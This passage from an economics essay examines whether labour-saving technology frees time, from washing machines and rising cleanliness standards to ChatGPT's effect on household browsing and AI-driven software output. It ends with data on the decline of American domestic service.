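Leisure stays at 33.3 hours in every column because the model's logarithms make the household spend a fixed share of its potential earnings on each of the three goods, whatever the prices. An hour of leisure costs an hour's wage, so a fixed share of potential earnings buys a fixed number of hours. In this model, a cheaper washing machine can shift time between housework and paid work but cannot add leisure. Ramey assumed this and did not test it, so her model is not evidence that appliances bring no leisure.

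The logarithms fix how willing the household is to swap one good for another, and the result changes when that willingness varies. Suppose the household again starts with 16.7 hours of housework, 50 of paid work and 33.3 of leisure, the elasticity between machines and hours is still 1, and the price of machines again falls to a quarter. If the three goods are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of 0.5), housework falls to 13.1 hours and leisure rises to 36.9. If they are good substitutes (an elasticity of 2), housework rises to 25 hours and leisure falls to 25. Paid work stays at 50 hours in both cases.

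The first household wants clean shirts but has little use for twice as many, so it takes part of the gain as free time. The second will readily give up restaurant meals and evenings off for home-cooked dinners, so when home cooking gets cheaper, it spends more time cooking.

Ramey describes a related model by Larry Jones, Rodolfo Manuelli and Ellen McGrattan (2003), who fixed the elasticity between machines and hours at 1 and varied how easily bought goods replace home goods. In their model, better home technology raises paid hours only if the two kinds of goods are complements, and lowers them if they are substitutes. They traced the opposite prediction of Greenwood and colleagues, that appliances send wives into paid jobs, to special assumptions in that model. Forecasting hours from the price of a machine therefore requires measuring at least two elasticities, which describe how well the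 machine replaces the worker and how much more of the product people want when it costs less. Ramey concluded that standard theory contains no "Cowan Paradox", since it allows any of the three outcomes.

### An elasticity of about 0.8

Ramey estimated the first of these, the elasticity of substitution, from a century of American data. The ratio of wages to appliance prices rose about 61-fold between 1900 and 2005. She found that each 1 percent increase in that ratio went with a 0.8 percent increase in appliances per hour of housework, which in her model means an elasticity of 0.8. With that value, the worked example gives 19 hours of housework after the price change, up from 16.7.

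The estimate is weak, and Ramey called it only suggestive. Both series rise for most of the century, so they would produce a slope even if neither affected the other. Her statistical tests could not rule out this kind of spurious relationship. She had no wage series for the whole period, so she used output per hour worked in place of wages, and she used the price of appliances instead of the rental cost the theory requires. Many of the housework hours before 1965 are interpolated between scattered diary studies.

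Her second comparison was between wages relative to appliance prices and the ratio of paid hours to housework hours. The slope was −0.051, which implies that the ratio falls by about 19 percent over a 61-fold rise in relative wages. Paid hours fell relative to housework between 1900 and 1960, when appliances were spreading fastest. An elasticity slightly below 1 would produce such a fall, but paid hours also fell for reasons unrelated to appliances, such as a shorter working week. The safest reading is that the elasticity was not far above 1, because an elasticity of 2 would have nearly eliminated housework over a 61-fold change, and that did not happen.

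The 1920s diaries support the same conclusion without relying on trends. Among Maud Wilson's Oregon women, having electricity and plumbing made no difference to housework hours, with a margin of error of about three and a half hours a week. If those utilities made machine power even four times cheaper, an elasticity of 2 would have cut housework by at least a fifth, or at least ten hours a week, which the diaries rule out. They cannot distinguish an elasticity of 0.8 from one of 1 or slightly higher, because the differences in hours would be too small to detect.

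That comparison has another weakness. Ramey had only 25 groups of women, and homes with electricity and plumbing were mostly in town. When she added a separate term for living in town, along with several other characteristics, the estimated effect of utilities became seven more hours of housework, with a standard error of almost ten. The estimate of zero comes from an equation that assumes town and farm housewives would otherwise have worked the same hours. That assumption is reasonable, since their average hours were almost equal, but the estimate depends heavily on it.

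### Owners and non-owners in Australia

Bittman, Rice and Wajcman had better data on the machines themselves, because the Australian survey listed the appliances in each diarist's home. They reported in *Appliances and their impact* that owning appliances rarely went with less unpaid work for women and sometimes went with more. The machines also did little to change how men and women divided the chores.

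In Ramey's model, that would mean an elasticity at or below 1. But the model compares one household before and after a price change, while the survey compares different households at one time. *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004), a reply in the same journal, accused the three researchers of mistaking differences between people for changes in behavior, despite knowing of the problem, which they called "unmeasured heterogeneity". The reply also disputed that the Australian survey was unusual. It said many diary studies since 1980 had recorded household equipment, but researchers seldom used the information because it is hard to interpret.

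The objection is strong for a machine that families choose to buy, because those with the most washing are the most likely to want a dryer. Adjusting for the number of children in each home removes some of this error, but no survey records how much a family cares about clean clothes.

Selection can also work in the other direction. A couple with two demanding jobs may buy a dishwasher and do little housework because they are short of time, and the dishwasher then appears to save hours of housework they would have skipped anyway. We can't tell from the Australian comparison alone which error is larger. The comparison is good evidence against the belief that a home full of appliances has little housework, but poor evidence that appliances *add* work.

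This problem affects the Oregon comparison less, because a farm wife could not get electricity if no power line ran near the farm, however much washing she had. Plumbing was more of a choice. Gershuny and Harms do not solve the problem either, because the change they call behavioral combines machines, new foods, fabrics and attitudes.

A convincing test of whether a machine frees time needs some households to be more likely to get it for reasons unrelated to how much work they have. Very few appliance studies met this condition. The best recent attempt is a study of a chatbot.

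### ChatGPT on home computers

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The households let Comscore, a media measurement company, install tracking software on their computers in exchange for free programs and similar rewards. The records list every site visited and the seconds spent there. By the end of 2024, 16.3 percent of households had opened ChatGPT on a home computer at least once, up from 9.3 percent a year earlier.

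The researchers had a language model sort about 160,000 websites into productive, leisure, mixed-use and advertising. Google, Amazon and online classrooms counted as productive, Facebook and ESPN as leisure, and YouTube as mixed. The productive category is broader than home production because it includes schooling, job hunting and some paid work. It is also rough, because Google alone makes up a quarter of productive time and, as UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* points out, a search counts as productive even if the person is looking for cat videos.

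People who take up ChatGPT differ from people who don't, as dryer owners differ from non-owners. Someone who has just lost a job may start using it for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but the job loss would explain both. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that makes a household more likely to adopt ChatGPT but should not otherwise affect its later browsing. Their instrument was the share of a household's browsing time in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, that went to sites whose main uses a chatbot could largely take over, such as Wikipedia or the study site Quizlet. They then compared the change in browsing from 2022 to 2024 among 42,886 households, matching households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area and adjusting for the broad topics they had browsed.

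A household one standard deviation higher on this measure was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. More and less exposed households followed similar paths during 2022, which is some evidence that the instrument was not reflecting an older trend.

| Estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024 | Change |
|---|---|
| Time on leisure sites | 4.5 times as much |
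| Time on all sites | 3.5 times as much |
| Time on productive sites | 1% more (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Leisure share of browsing | up 31 percentage points |
| Productive share of browsing | down 21 percentage points |

Households used ChatGPT mainly for productive tasks, not entertainment. In the half-hours when they used it, 80 percent of their browsing was on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than among similar households that never used it. Adopters also spent a smaller share of their time on search engines and news and a larger share on games. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made online chores quicker and that households spent the time they saved on leisure.

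### How the efficiency gain is calculated

The gain they report, 76 to 176 percent, comes from a model because nobody recorded how many chores got done. Blank and colleagues first used rainy weather, which keeps people indoors, to estimate how people normally divide extra time online. When total browsing rises by 1 percent, leisure browsing rises by 1.37 percent and productive browsing by 0.93 percent. On that pattern, a household whose leisure browsing grew 4.5-fold should also have spent about 2.8 times as long on productive sites, but it spent about the same as before. The model accounts for the shortfall with the assumption that the tasks became faster and the household did not want many more of them done.

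Adopters spent as much time on productive sites as before, so the data don't show them spending less time on online chores. Their extra time on leisure sites must have come from some other part of the day. If the chores did get quicker, households must have done more of them in the same time, as housewives did with their washing machines in 1965.

The figure of 176 percent is also not what it appears to be. Blank and colleagues call it a "scaled" gain. If a task becomes (1 + δ) times as efficient, the scaled figure is

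(1 + δ)^(1 − η) − 1

where η describes how strongly households respond when a task gets easier, and is below 1 for things they need but soon have enough of. At the value of η they prefer, about 0.84, undoing the scaling turns the 76 percent into a 32-fold increase in efficiency and the 176 percent into one of more than 500-fold. None of the combinations in their calculation gives less than about 23-fold. Their own example of a dramatic saving is a leaking faucet that used to take 20 to 30 minutes of research and now takes under two, which is about 10- to 15-fold. The average across all online chores cannot plausibly be larger than that.

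The paper and press coverage therefore should not compare the 76 to 176 percent with workplace results such as a 40 percent cut in the time professionals needed for writing tasks and a 34 percent gain for novice customer-support agents. Those results are direct measurements of work done, while the household figure combines the speed of chores with people's tastes. When the figure for speed alone comes out so high, the most likely explanation is that something besides faster chores raised leisure browsing, or that the estimate of that rise is too large.

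The estimate is probably too large. The study's direct finding is that households one standard deviation more exposed increased their leisure browsing by only about 4 percent. The 4.5-fold rise comes from dividing that increase by the 2.5 percent of households that adopted ChatGPT because of the exposure. This attributes the whole increase to those few households, so any error in counting them changes the estimate a lot. The data miss people who used ChatGPT only on a phone or at work. If exposure actually led twice as many households to use it, the rise per adopter would be about 2.1-fold.

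The estimates are also very uncertain. The 95 percent range for leisure browsing runs from about 1.1 times as much to about 18 times. For productive browsing, it runs from a fall of nearly two-thirds to almost a tripling. Productive browsing is described as unchanged only because the study could not detect a change, and the range could easily include a real saving of several hours. The study measured the shift in shares far more precisely, so its more reliable finding is that a larger share of adopters' home browsing went to leisure.

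Some of that tilt may come from the instrument. A household that spent much of 2021 on school sites may have included a student who had finished by 2024 and had more time for games. The controls for browsing topics account for part of this, and the flat trends in 2022 are evidence against it, but a student who graduated in 2023 would not show up in either check.

### What a home computer does not record

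Comscore's software tracks only the family computer, not phones, television sets or anything people do away from a screen, and Blank and colleagues warn against extending their results to unpaid work as a whole. A person who moves an evening of Netflix from the television to a laptop, or an hour of social media from phone to computer, appears in these records to have more leisure but has gained no free time. Because total browsing grew 3.5 times while productive browsing did not shrink, shifts of this kind would explain the pattern about as well as faster chores do.

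Cooking, cleaning and laundry matter even more for the comparison with appliances. They take American women about 12 hours a week, and a chatbot can suggest a recipe but cannot cook it. ChatGPT can speed up online research, bookings and forms, but these are the smaller part of home production for most households. Ramey's model also implies that when a tool replaces only a small part of the work, even a very large improvement in the tool has little effect on the hours worked.

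In *AI's big productivity boost?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a fellow, Blank says the hopeful view of the result is that people get through tedious tasks faster. The less hopeful view is that they do not seem to use the time to learn new skills. Both views assume that time was freed, which the browsing records do not establish. A survey that collected full time diaries from the same people before and after they started using a chatbot could settle the question, at far less cost than tracking 200,000 computers.

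## Rising standards and growing workloads

Cowan wrote in Invention & Technology that by the 1980s the average American housewife was washing roughly ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. The time spent on laundry had barely changed, from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964. Ramey's model can produce a result like this without any change in tastes, but Cowan thought that people had also come to expect more.

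Rising standards means that people come to expect more or better output, which uses up time a machine has saved. This differs from doing more of a task only because it takes less time and effort. If the washing machine disappeared, a family that had washed more only because it was easier would go back to its old amount of laundry, while a family with higher standards would scrub the larger pile by hand or pay a laundry to do it.

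Some of the extra output is more of the same thing, such as two fresh sheets a week instead of one. Some is better quality, as when a vacuum cleaner removed dust that a broom mostly moved a foot or two. The rest is tasks that households had not done before, such as sterilizing a baby's bottles. Anyone can weigh laundry, but nobody recorded how clean the carpets were, and a new task appears in a time diary only as extra hours.

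### Parkinson's law and the Jevons paradox

The historian C. Northcote Parkinson proposed in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available for it. On that view, a woman with a free afternoon takes longer to do the same wash. Checking whether output rose would test this. If hours stayed the same and the household had no more clean clothes than before, the work had only expanded to fill the time.

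The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. In housework the resource is human time, so the same effect would mean that people spent more total hours on housework after a machine arrived than before.

Suppose a household spends 10 hours a week on laundry and a machine halves the time each pound takes:

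| | Laundry washed (before = 100) | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| The household washes as much as before | 100 | 5 |
| Parkinson's law | 100 | 10 |
| Standards rise enough to use up the whole saving | 200 | 10 |
| Jevons paradox | 240 | 12 |

Parkinson's law (work expands to fill the time available) and rising standards can produce the same hours of housework, so a time diary can't distinguish them. Laundry is a case of rising standards if Cowan's estimate of a tenfold increase in the amount washed is even roughly right. In her figures, laundry hours also rose by 7 percent, a very mild Jevons effect, though total housework did not rise.

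A tenfold increase in laundry is probably too high an estimate for the period the hours cover. Doing ten times as much laundry in 6.2 hours would mean that each pound took about a ninth as long as in 1925, but the farm wife's new equipment made her only 3.5 times as fast. Cowan's weights run to the 1980s, when families had dryers and no-iron fabrics, while the hours stop at 1964.

In 1965 women with paid jobs did about half as much housework as women without them, which looks like Parkinson's law. But the employed women also had more money to spend on substitutes for their own housework and often had fewer people to look after. To show that housewives were stretching the work to fill their time, a researcher would have to know that the employed women's homes were as clean and their dinners as good, and the diaries don't record either.

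### Cowan's argument

Cowan made her case first in an article, *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976), and then in a book, *More Work for Mother* (1983). For the article, she studied the stories and advertisements in magazines such as the *Ladies' Home Journal* and treated their readers as the middle class. She dated the most drastic changes to the years between the First World War and the Depression, when electric irons, gas stoves and bathrooms came into these homes. The housewife's job grew in the same years. The housewife had fewer children than her mother, but magazine writers expected her to prepare special infant formula, weigh the baby every day, consult teachers often and isolate a child with the slightest illness. She also had to learn to shop, since her mother had rarely bought clothing or towels ready-made.

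Cowan's best-known examples come from laundry. When men stopped wearing shirts with detachable collars and cuffs, their wives had to wash and iron the whole shirt instead of washing only the parts that got dirty. Housewives who had put one clean sheet on the bed each week, moving the top sheet to the bottom, began to change both. Teenagers who had changed their underwear every weekend began to change it every day. Families had once taken their rugs outside and beaten them twice a year, but now they vacuumed them weekly or even daily. Families with vacuum cleaners also had more carpet to clean, because they were moving into larger homes and buying wall-to-wall carpet.

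A new bathroom ended the work of carrying and heating water, but as Cowan pointed out, it was one more room to keep scrupulously clean.

The car fits the idea of rising standards less well, because it moved work from the delivery man to the housewife and gave the family little more than before. In Muncie, Indiana, about 125 families owned a horse and buggy in the 1890s, and by 1923 the town had 6,222 passenger cars. Housewives learned to drive, and grocers, bakers and doctors stopped coming to the door. One time-use expert whom Cowan quotes in Invention & Technology estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

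In Ramey's figures, shopping, household management and travel took up most of the time that town housewives had saved on the old chores by 1965. Higher standards of cleanliness can therefore explain why time spent washing and cleaning did not fall further, but not most of the new hours.

Cowan called a rise in standards likely but "not something that can be proved", because people seldom write down how often they change the sheets. Her evidence was indirect. A Bryn Mawr College study, published around the end of the Second World War, found that farm housewives worked about 61 hours a week, women in small cities 78 and women in large cities 81. Cowan had expected the reverse, because city women had the most conveniences. These hours are far above those in other diary studies, which suggests that the study defined housework unusually broadly, but the ranking is still hard to explain if conveniences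 shortened the week.

Cowan proposed that advertisers linked the machines to the higher standards. Companies selling soap, cereal and appliances paid for campaigns that played on guilt, portraying a mother as having failed her children if she sent them to school in soiled clothes or overlooked the germs behind the bathroom sink. These companies gained because housewives who took on more tasks bought more products. Cowan called this explanation a hypothesis supported by little more than plausibility. She also conceded that the guilt in the advertisements might reflect new advertising techniques rather than a change in how readers felt. Doctors and welfare agencies had started the practice of constantly weighing babies, though cereal makers used it.

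Decades later, Daminger noted that, to her knowledge, no one had yet proved that the arrival of appliances caused the rise in standards of cleanliness.

### Mokyr's argument from germs

Mokyr (2000) argued in *Why was there more Work for Mother?* that women cleaned more because they had learned that dirt could kill their children. He traced the extra housework to three changes in knowledge. From about 1815 reformers collected statistics that linked filth with disease, and in the 1850s John Snow and William Budd showed that water carried cholera and typhoid. After 1865 Louis Pasteur and others established that germs cause infectious disease. Around the First World War, researchers found that scurvy, rickets and pellagra came from poor diets, which added nutrition to the housewife's duties.

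Mokyr put the argument into a model. A household's belief about its own health is

H = E + Σ (A − ε) F(X, L)

E is the part of health that the family cannot affect. F is the effect that the best science of the day assigns to goods X, such as soap and vegetables, combined with hours of housework L, summed over all the goods. A measures how close that science comes to the true effect, and ε measures how far the household's knowledge lags behind the science. For boiling milk, A − ε is 1 for someone who fully understands the danger and zero for someone who has never heard of germs and boils milk only if she prefers the taste.

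She then does housework up to the point where the last hour is worth as much to her as an hour of leisure:

(value of health) × (effect of an hour on health) × (A − ε) + (pleasure of the work itself) = value of an hour of leisure

In this model, a woman spends more hours on housework if she learns more about germs, or if she cares more about each child's health because she has fewer children. She also spends more hours if the work becomes less unpleasant, because her dislike of it then offsets less of the benefit. A washing machine that only made laundry less exhausting could therefore increase the time she chose to spend on it.

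Mokyr focused much of his attention on how the lag, ε, shrank. A British ladies' association distributed 1.5 million health tracts between 1857 and 1881, and its volunteers made millions of home visits. Schools taught girls domestic science. In 1927 American soap manufacturers founded the Cleanliness Institute, which gave schools storybooks and teachers' guides about germs. Mokyr treats advertising as one of several ways of spreading a belief that began with scientists. He adds that advertisers gained nothing from housework in itself, and that firms also sold many products that reduced it, such as cake mixes and disposable paper goods.

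People could also overestimate the health benefits of cleaning, which in the model means an A − ε above 1. Between 1900 and 1904 popular magazines warned that books, postage stamps and barber shops spread disease. In 1932 *Good Housekeeping* explained how to disinfect picture frames. Women tried to sterilize pots and pans that only needed washing, and they worked to remove dust because bacteriologists had wrongly called it a major carrier of germs.

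### What would separate the two explanations

The two accounts overlap, since Cowan also described the fear of what the magazines she studied called the "household germ". They differ on what came first, which can be tested in several ways.

Germ theory can explain only some of the added housework in Cowan's examples. It can account for boiled bottles, clean bed linen and scrubbed sinks, but not for music lessons, curtains hand-stitched to match the room, or ironing a whole shirt where a clean collar had been enough.

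Timing also bears on Mokyr's explanation. Most of the hygiene campaigns came before 1914, while washing machines and vacuum cleaners spread mainly from the 1920s on. If Mokyr is right, housework should have grown before the machines arrived, and in homes that never got them. Ramey's estimate for 1900 can't test this, because she projected it from diaries of the 1920s. Horrell and Humphries found a long rise in housework in British homes with little new equipment, which counts against any explanation that depends on machines. But the rise began well before Pasteur, so people did not need germ theory to raise their standards either.

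Mokyr's explanation fits the end of the period less well. He suggests that antibiotics, which came into use after the Second World War, let standards slip by making infections less dangerous. Yet the big fall in American housewives' hours came only after 1965. Habit could explain the delay, if women kept house as their mothers had taught them. Fear of infection less easily explains why families washed more and more clothes into the 1980s.

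A better test would compare household soap purchases or the weight of the weekly wash in towns before and after the health visitors came, and before and after the power lines came, to see which event the extra cleaning followed. Without such data, the most plausible explanation is that new knowledge led to much of the extra care of infants, food and kitchens before 1940, and easier washing led to much of the later growth in laundry.

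### Whether the higher standards were worth having

If people did the extra housework to fight germs, some of it saved lives. British infant mortality fell by more than two-thirds between 1899 and 1942, before antibiotics were available to most families. Mokyr considers housework and goods that improved health a major factor in the sharp fall in deaths after 1870. Mokyr and Stein gave household decision makers much of the credit for longer life expectancy, alongside scientists, doctors and civil servants.

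In the same decades, cities were building sewers and cleaning up their water and milk, and incomes were rising, so the fall in mortality doesn't show how much scrubbing contributed. Mokyr says historians don't know the effect of an hour of cleaning and so can't tell how much women overdid it. He points out that women with paid jobs now do far less housework with no known harm to health, which suggests that the last hours of cleaning do little for health today. But that is poor evidence about 1910, when a contaminated bottle could kill a baby and no drug could cure the infection.

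Preventing illness also saved time. According to Invention & Technology, measles might mean a month of nursing a bedridden child, and pneumonia might mean six months of bed rest. A mother who kept her kitchen clean could avoid some of this nursing, but the time she saved does not appear in the diaries.

The benefit therefore varied widely by task. Clean milk and boiled water were probably worth almost any amount of a mother's time. Sterilizing saucepans was nearly worthless, and a second clean sheet was pleasant. Mokyr defends women who did too much on the grounds that they could not know in advance which chores mattered, and a mistake might kill a child.

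### Whether people simply became richer

Families with more money buy more clothes, larger houses and thicker carpets, which all need looking after. Standards might have risen even without the machines. Mokyr accepts much of this, writing that housework had to grow in large part because consumption did.

However, income alone does not predict constant hours of housework. Richer people also want more leisure, so some of the gain should have gone to leisure. Mokyr reports that hours of housework have no clear connection with income in modern surveys.

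Income alone could not have produced the increase in laundry either. At the speed of 1925, ten times the laundry would have taken a housewife 58 hours a week, more than all her housework took, and even four times as much would have taken 23 hours. Before the machines, only a family that paid other people to do the washing could keep up that standard. Cowan observed in her 1983 book, as quoted by Mokyr, that the housewife of 1950 produced alone what her counterpart of 1850 had needed three or four helpers to produce. The middle-class standard was old, but more people could now reach it.

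The best explanation is that rising incomes made people want more, while machines kept the extra work from taking the whole week. Which of the two contributed more makes little difference when predicting hours, since the saved time went into producing more either way. The distinction matters more for AI, which can make output much easier to produce within a year or two, before incomes have had time to rise.

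### A technology company where nobody asked for more

Historians of housework have data on how long people worked but not on how much they did. Researchers who study programmers have the opposite problem, because programmers' software records every change they make but not how long they work.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how AI affected workloads at a US technology company with about 200 employees. Ye described the research in an interview with Laura Counts, who writes for the university's business school. For eight months, Ye regularly watched people at work, sat in on meetings and held more than 40 interviews. The company made AI tools widely available but did not require anyone to use them, and the researchers began without a hypothesis about whether AI would reduce work.

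They found that people took on more work, with some attempting tasks that had belonged to a colleague or that nobody would have tried before. Many sent prompts during lunch, before meetings or in the evening, and some ran several AI agents at once while reviewing code or attending a meeting. Most of this extra work consisted of new tasks, the category in which Cowan put infant formula and shopping. Ye also described something close to rising standards in the strict sense, as output that had once taken special effort gradually came to be expected.

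In *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) compares this with the effects of older office tools. Graphic designers used to make slides for special occasions, but PowerPoint led well-paid professionals to make their own, and they did it badly. Email made messages easier to send, so people sent many more of them. Harford gives no measurements, so his examples illustrate the mechanism but don't test it.

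The Berkeley research is similarly limited as evidence about hours. Ranganathan and Ye reported that employees spread work over more hours of the day, but this need not mean more hours in total, since someone who sends a prompt at nine in the evening may have stopped early that afternoon. Ye's account mentions neither a count of hours nor a comparison group without AI. The diary studies also found that busy people tend to overestimate how long they work. The research is good evidence that workloads widened at that company, but weak evidence that the working week got longer.

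### A company that asked for twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each completed per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it enters the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

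The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether AI caused it. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

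He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this invites people to split their work into smaller pieces, which would raise the count without raising output. At the level of AI use reached by April 2026, pull requests adding features had roughly doubled and those fixing bugs had grown 2.6-fold. Part of the increase was new work, because managers who had written little code began to contribute more. But longer code is not necessarily better, and the researchers had no measure of what the extra lines accomplished.

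By one measure, standards fell, as the share of pull requests that got a written comment from a human reviewer dropped from 39 to 21 percent. The number of pull requests in the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and the company let AI tools do much of the checking. The share of pull requests that developers later had to reverse did not rise, though that is a coarse measure of quality.

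### Whether anyone measured the hours

The closest measure of working hours comes from He and colleagues, who had no record of hours and instead used the times at which developers submitted or reviewed code. The average developer was active on 14.1 days a month before the order and 15.2 in April 2026, an increase of 8 percent. Activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent of the total, and after developers adopted AI, the gap between their first and last recorded actions of the day widened by about 40 minutes. Extra days account for at most a fifth of the rise in output.

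Output doubled while active days rose by 8 percent, so each pull request took about half as many days as before. Nearly all of the time saved went into more pull requests, as it had with laundry. This comparison is limited because the records miss a good part of the working day, since the average gap between first and last action was only 4.7 hours at the start. The records could also overstate the change, because a developer who submits more code leaves more timestamps even in a day of the same length.

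A report from Multitudes, a company that sells tools for managing engineering teams, has the same problem. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, more than 500 developers merged 27.2 percent more pull requests and submitted 19.6 percent more code outside their normal hours. The developers could have worked longer evenings, but the two increases are close enough that they could instead have produced more code per hour in evenings of the same length. Multitudes' founder, Lauren Peate, says people described pressure to get more done in interviews, which suggests longer hours, but the report does not prove that AI caused the change.

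Harford explains why theory can't tell us whether higher productivity will shorten working hours. A freelance programmer who can do ten hours' work in two might take the rest of the day off, because she can earn the same income with less effort. Or she might work longer, because each hour now pays five times as much.

### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, before private use of such tools was common. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents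 that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

The effect shrank at each step toward a finished product:

| Output per developer, all tools together | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions that users can install) | 30% |

None of these outcomes measures hours. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage, so more code does very little to replace a reviewer. A programmer whose tools write code three times as fast may therefore spend the saved time checking it.

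The same researchers looked for the extra software in four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any, and a larger share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to discover them.

A large increase in software is not by itself a sign that standards have risen, because a developer can publish an app that nobody wants. When a housewife changed both sheets, by contrast, her own family slept on them, and she could have gone back to changing one if they had not cared. The data leave out programs that companies sell to other companies, whose customers may be waiting for new features. The company that doubled its pull requests sells such programs, but He and colleagues had no records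 of what its customers received.

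## The decline of domestic service: workers displaced or workers leaving

When machines made chores quicker, housewives produced more and kept working. The number of servants, who did the same chores for pay, fell from 94 per 1,000 American families in 1900 to 34 in 1950.

A family displaces its laundress if it buys a washing machine and stops employing her because the machine, or the wife using it, now does the work. Exit means leaving an occupation for a better alternative, as when a cook quits for a better job in a factory. Her former employers may then buy an electric range because they can't find another cook. In both cases, the next census would record one fewer servant and one more appliance in the household.

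Pay can help show whether servants were displaced or left for better jobs. If families want fewer servants, the women still looking for this work compete for fewer jobs, and their pay falls relative to other workers'. If women leave for better jobs, families have to offer more to keep the rest, and servants' relative pay rises. The comparison has to be with other workers because nearly all money wages rose after 1900. But where servants can easily move to other work at the same wage, the comparison may not reveal displacement, because displaced women take other jobs and servants' pay keeps pace with everyone else's, however many servant jobs disappear.

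### How many servants there were

The economist George Stigler made the census figures comparable. In *The Number of Servants, 1900-1940* (1946), he counted cooks, laundresses, untrained nurses and other servants, and in *Routine Personal Services* (1956), he extended the series to 1950.

| United States | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servants (thousands) | 1,509 | 1,867 | 1,484 | 2,025 | 2,098 | 1,513 |
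| of whom laundresses (thousands) | 298 | 528 | 392 | 358 | 207 | |
| Servants per 1,000 families | 94 | 94 | 62 | 68 | 60 | 34 |
| Workers in power laundries, one or two years earlier (thousands) | | 124 | 153 | 265 | 254 | 317 |

The number of servants rose by more than a third between 1900 and 1940, but the number of families more than doubled, so there were fewer servants per family. Stigler thought the 1920 count was too low, which would exaggerate both the fall after 1910 and the recovery in the 1920s. The number fell again in the 1940s, by 10 percent according to Stigler's text but by 28 percent according to his table. A fuller 1950 count of 1.73 million, which is less comparable with earlier years, gives a fall of 18 percent.

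Domestic service also declined in other countries, from a higher starting point. Britain had 192 servants per 1,000 families in 1901 and 145 in 1931. Germany had 145 in 1895 and 72 in 1933.

The total hours servants worked fell faster than the number of servants. The average American household had about 8 hours of servants' work a week in 1900 and about 1 by 1950. Combined with Stigler's counts of servants, these figures imply that each servant worked about 85 hours a week in 1900 and about 30 in 1950. The census probably missed 10 to 20 percent of servants, which would make the true hours shorter, but the change fits a shift from live-in maids to women who came by the day.

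### Laundresses and the washing machine

Laundresses were the first servants to go, which is what we would expect if appliances displaced servants. The washing machine did more of a laundress's job than any machine did of a cook's or a nursemaid's. The number of laundresses fell by 61 percent between 1910 and 1940, while the number of all other servants rose by about 40 percent. Measured per 1,000 families, laundresses account for about three-fifths of the decline in servants over those thirty years.

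That share depends on the 1910 count of laundresses, which may be too high. Their reported number grew by 77 percent in the previous decade, far more than that of any other kind of servant, and a change in how census-takers recorded washing at home could explain part of the jump. If the decline is measured from 1900 instead, laundresses account for a little over a third of it.

Until 1930, the machines that replaced laundresses were mostly outside the home. Between 1910 and 1930 the number of laundresses fell by 170,000, while power laundries, which washed clothes in factories, added about 140,000 workers. Only a fifth of homes had a washing machine by the end of the 1920s. In the 1930s the number of laundresses fell by another 151,000, but power laundries shrank slightly and washing machines spread to about half of homes. Workers leaving for better jobs is a poor explanation for that decade's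 decline, because the Depression left few better jobs. Poverty alone doesn't explain it well either, because families that could no longer afford a laundress should also have dismissed their cooks and maids, whose numbers rose.

Buyers thought of the washing machine as a replacement for hired help. *Factors Affecting the Income of Servants* (Stigler, 1946) reprints the winning letter from a 1913 washing machine sales contest, in which a man listed what his machine saved him. The largest item was $63 in wages to servants and washerwomen.

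Appliances explain the decline of other kinds of domestic service less well. Before 1940, the number of servants per family fell most sharply between 1910 and 1920, but manufacturers sold only about 70,000 washing machines in 1916, and vacuum cleaners were just as new. In the 1920s, when both spread quickly, the number of servants per family rose. Factories also took over some of the cook's work. Commercial bakeries used 15 percent of the country's wheat flour in 1899 and 43 percent in 1939, and output of canned vegetables per person grew fivefold. Families also had fewer children to look after and took in fewer boarders.

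### What happened to servants' pay

Stigler used wages to decide whether families wanted fewer servants or had trouble finding them. Between 1899 and 1939, servants' money wages rose by about 130 percent. Manufacturing wages rose at least as much, and national income per worker grew by about 140 percent. He concluded that families' demand for servants had declined, since a shortage of willing women would have pushed pay up faster.

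Stigler compared states in 1940 and estimated that a 1 percent rise in servants' wages cut the number of servants families employed by 2.3 percent, while a 1 percent rise in family income raised it by 2.0 percent. The two effects nearly cancel when wages and incomes grow at the same rate, so how much of the decline higher wages could have caused depends mainly on how fast wages grew relative to incomes.

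| | 1900 to 1940 | 1940 to 1950 |
|---|---|---|
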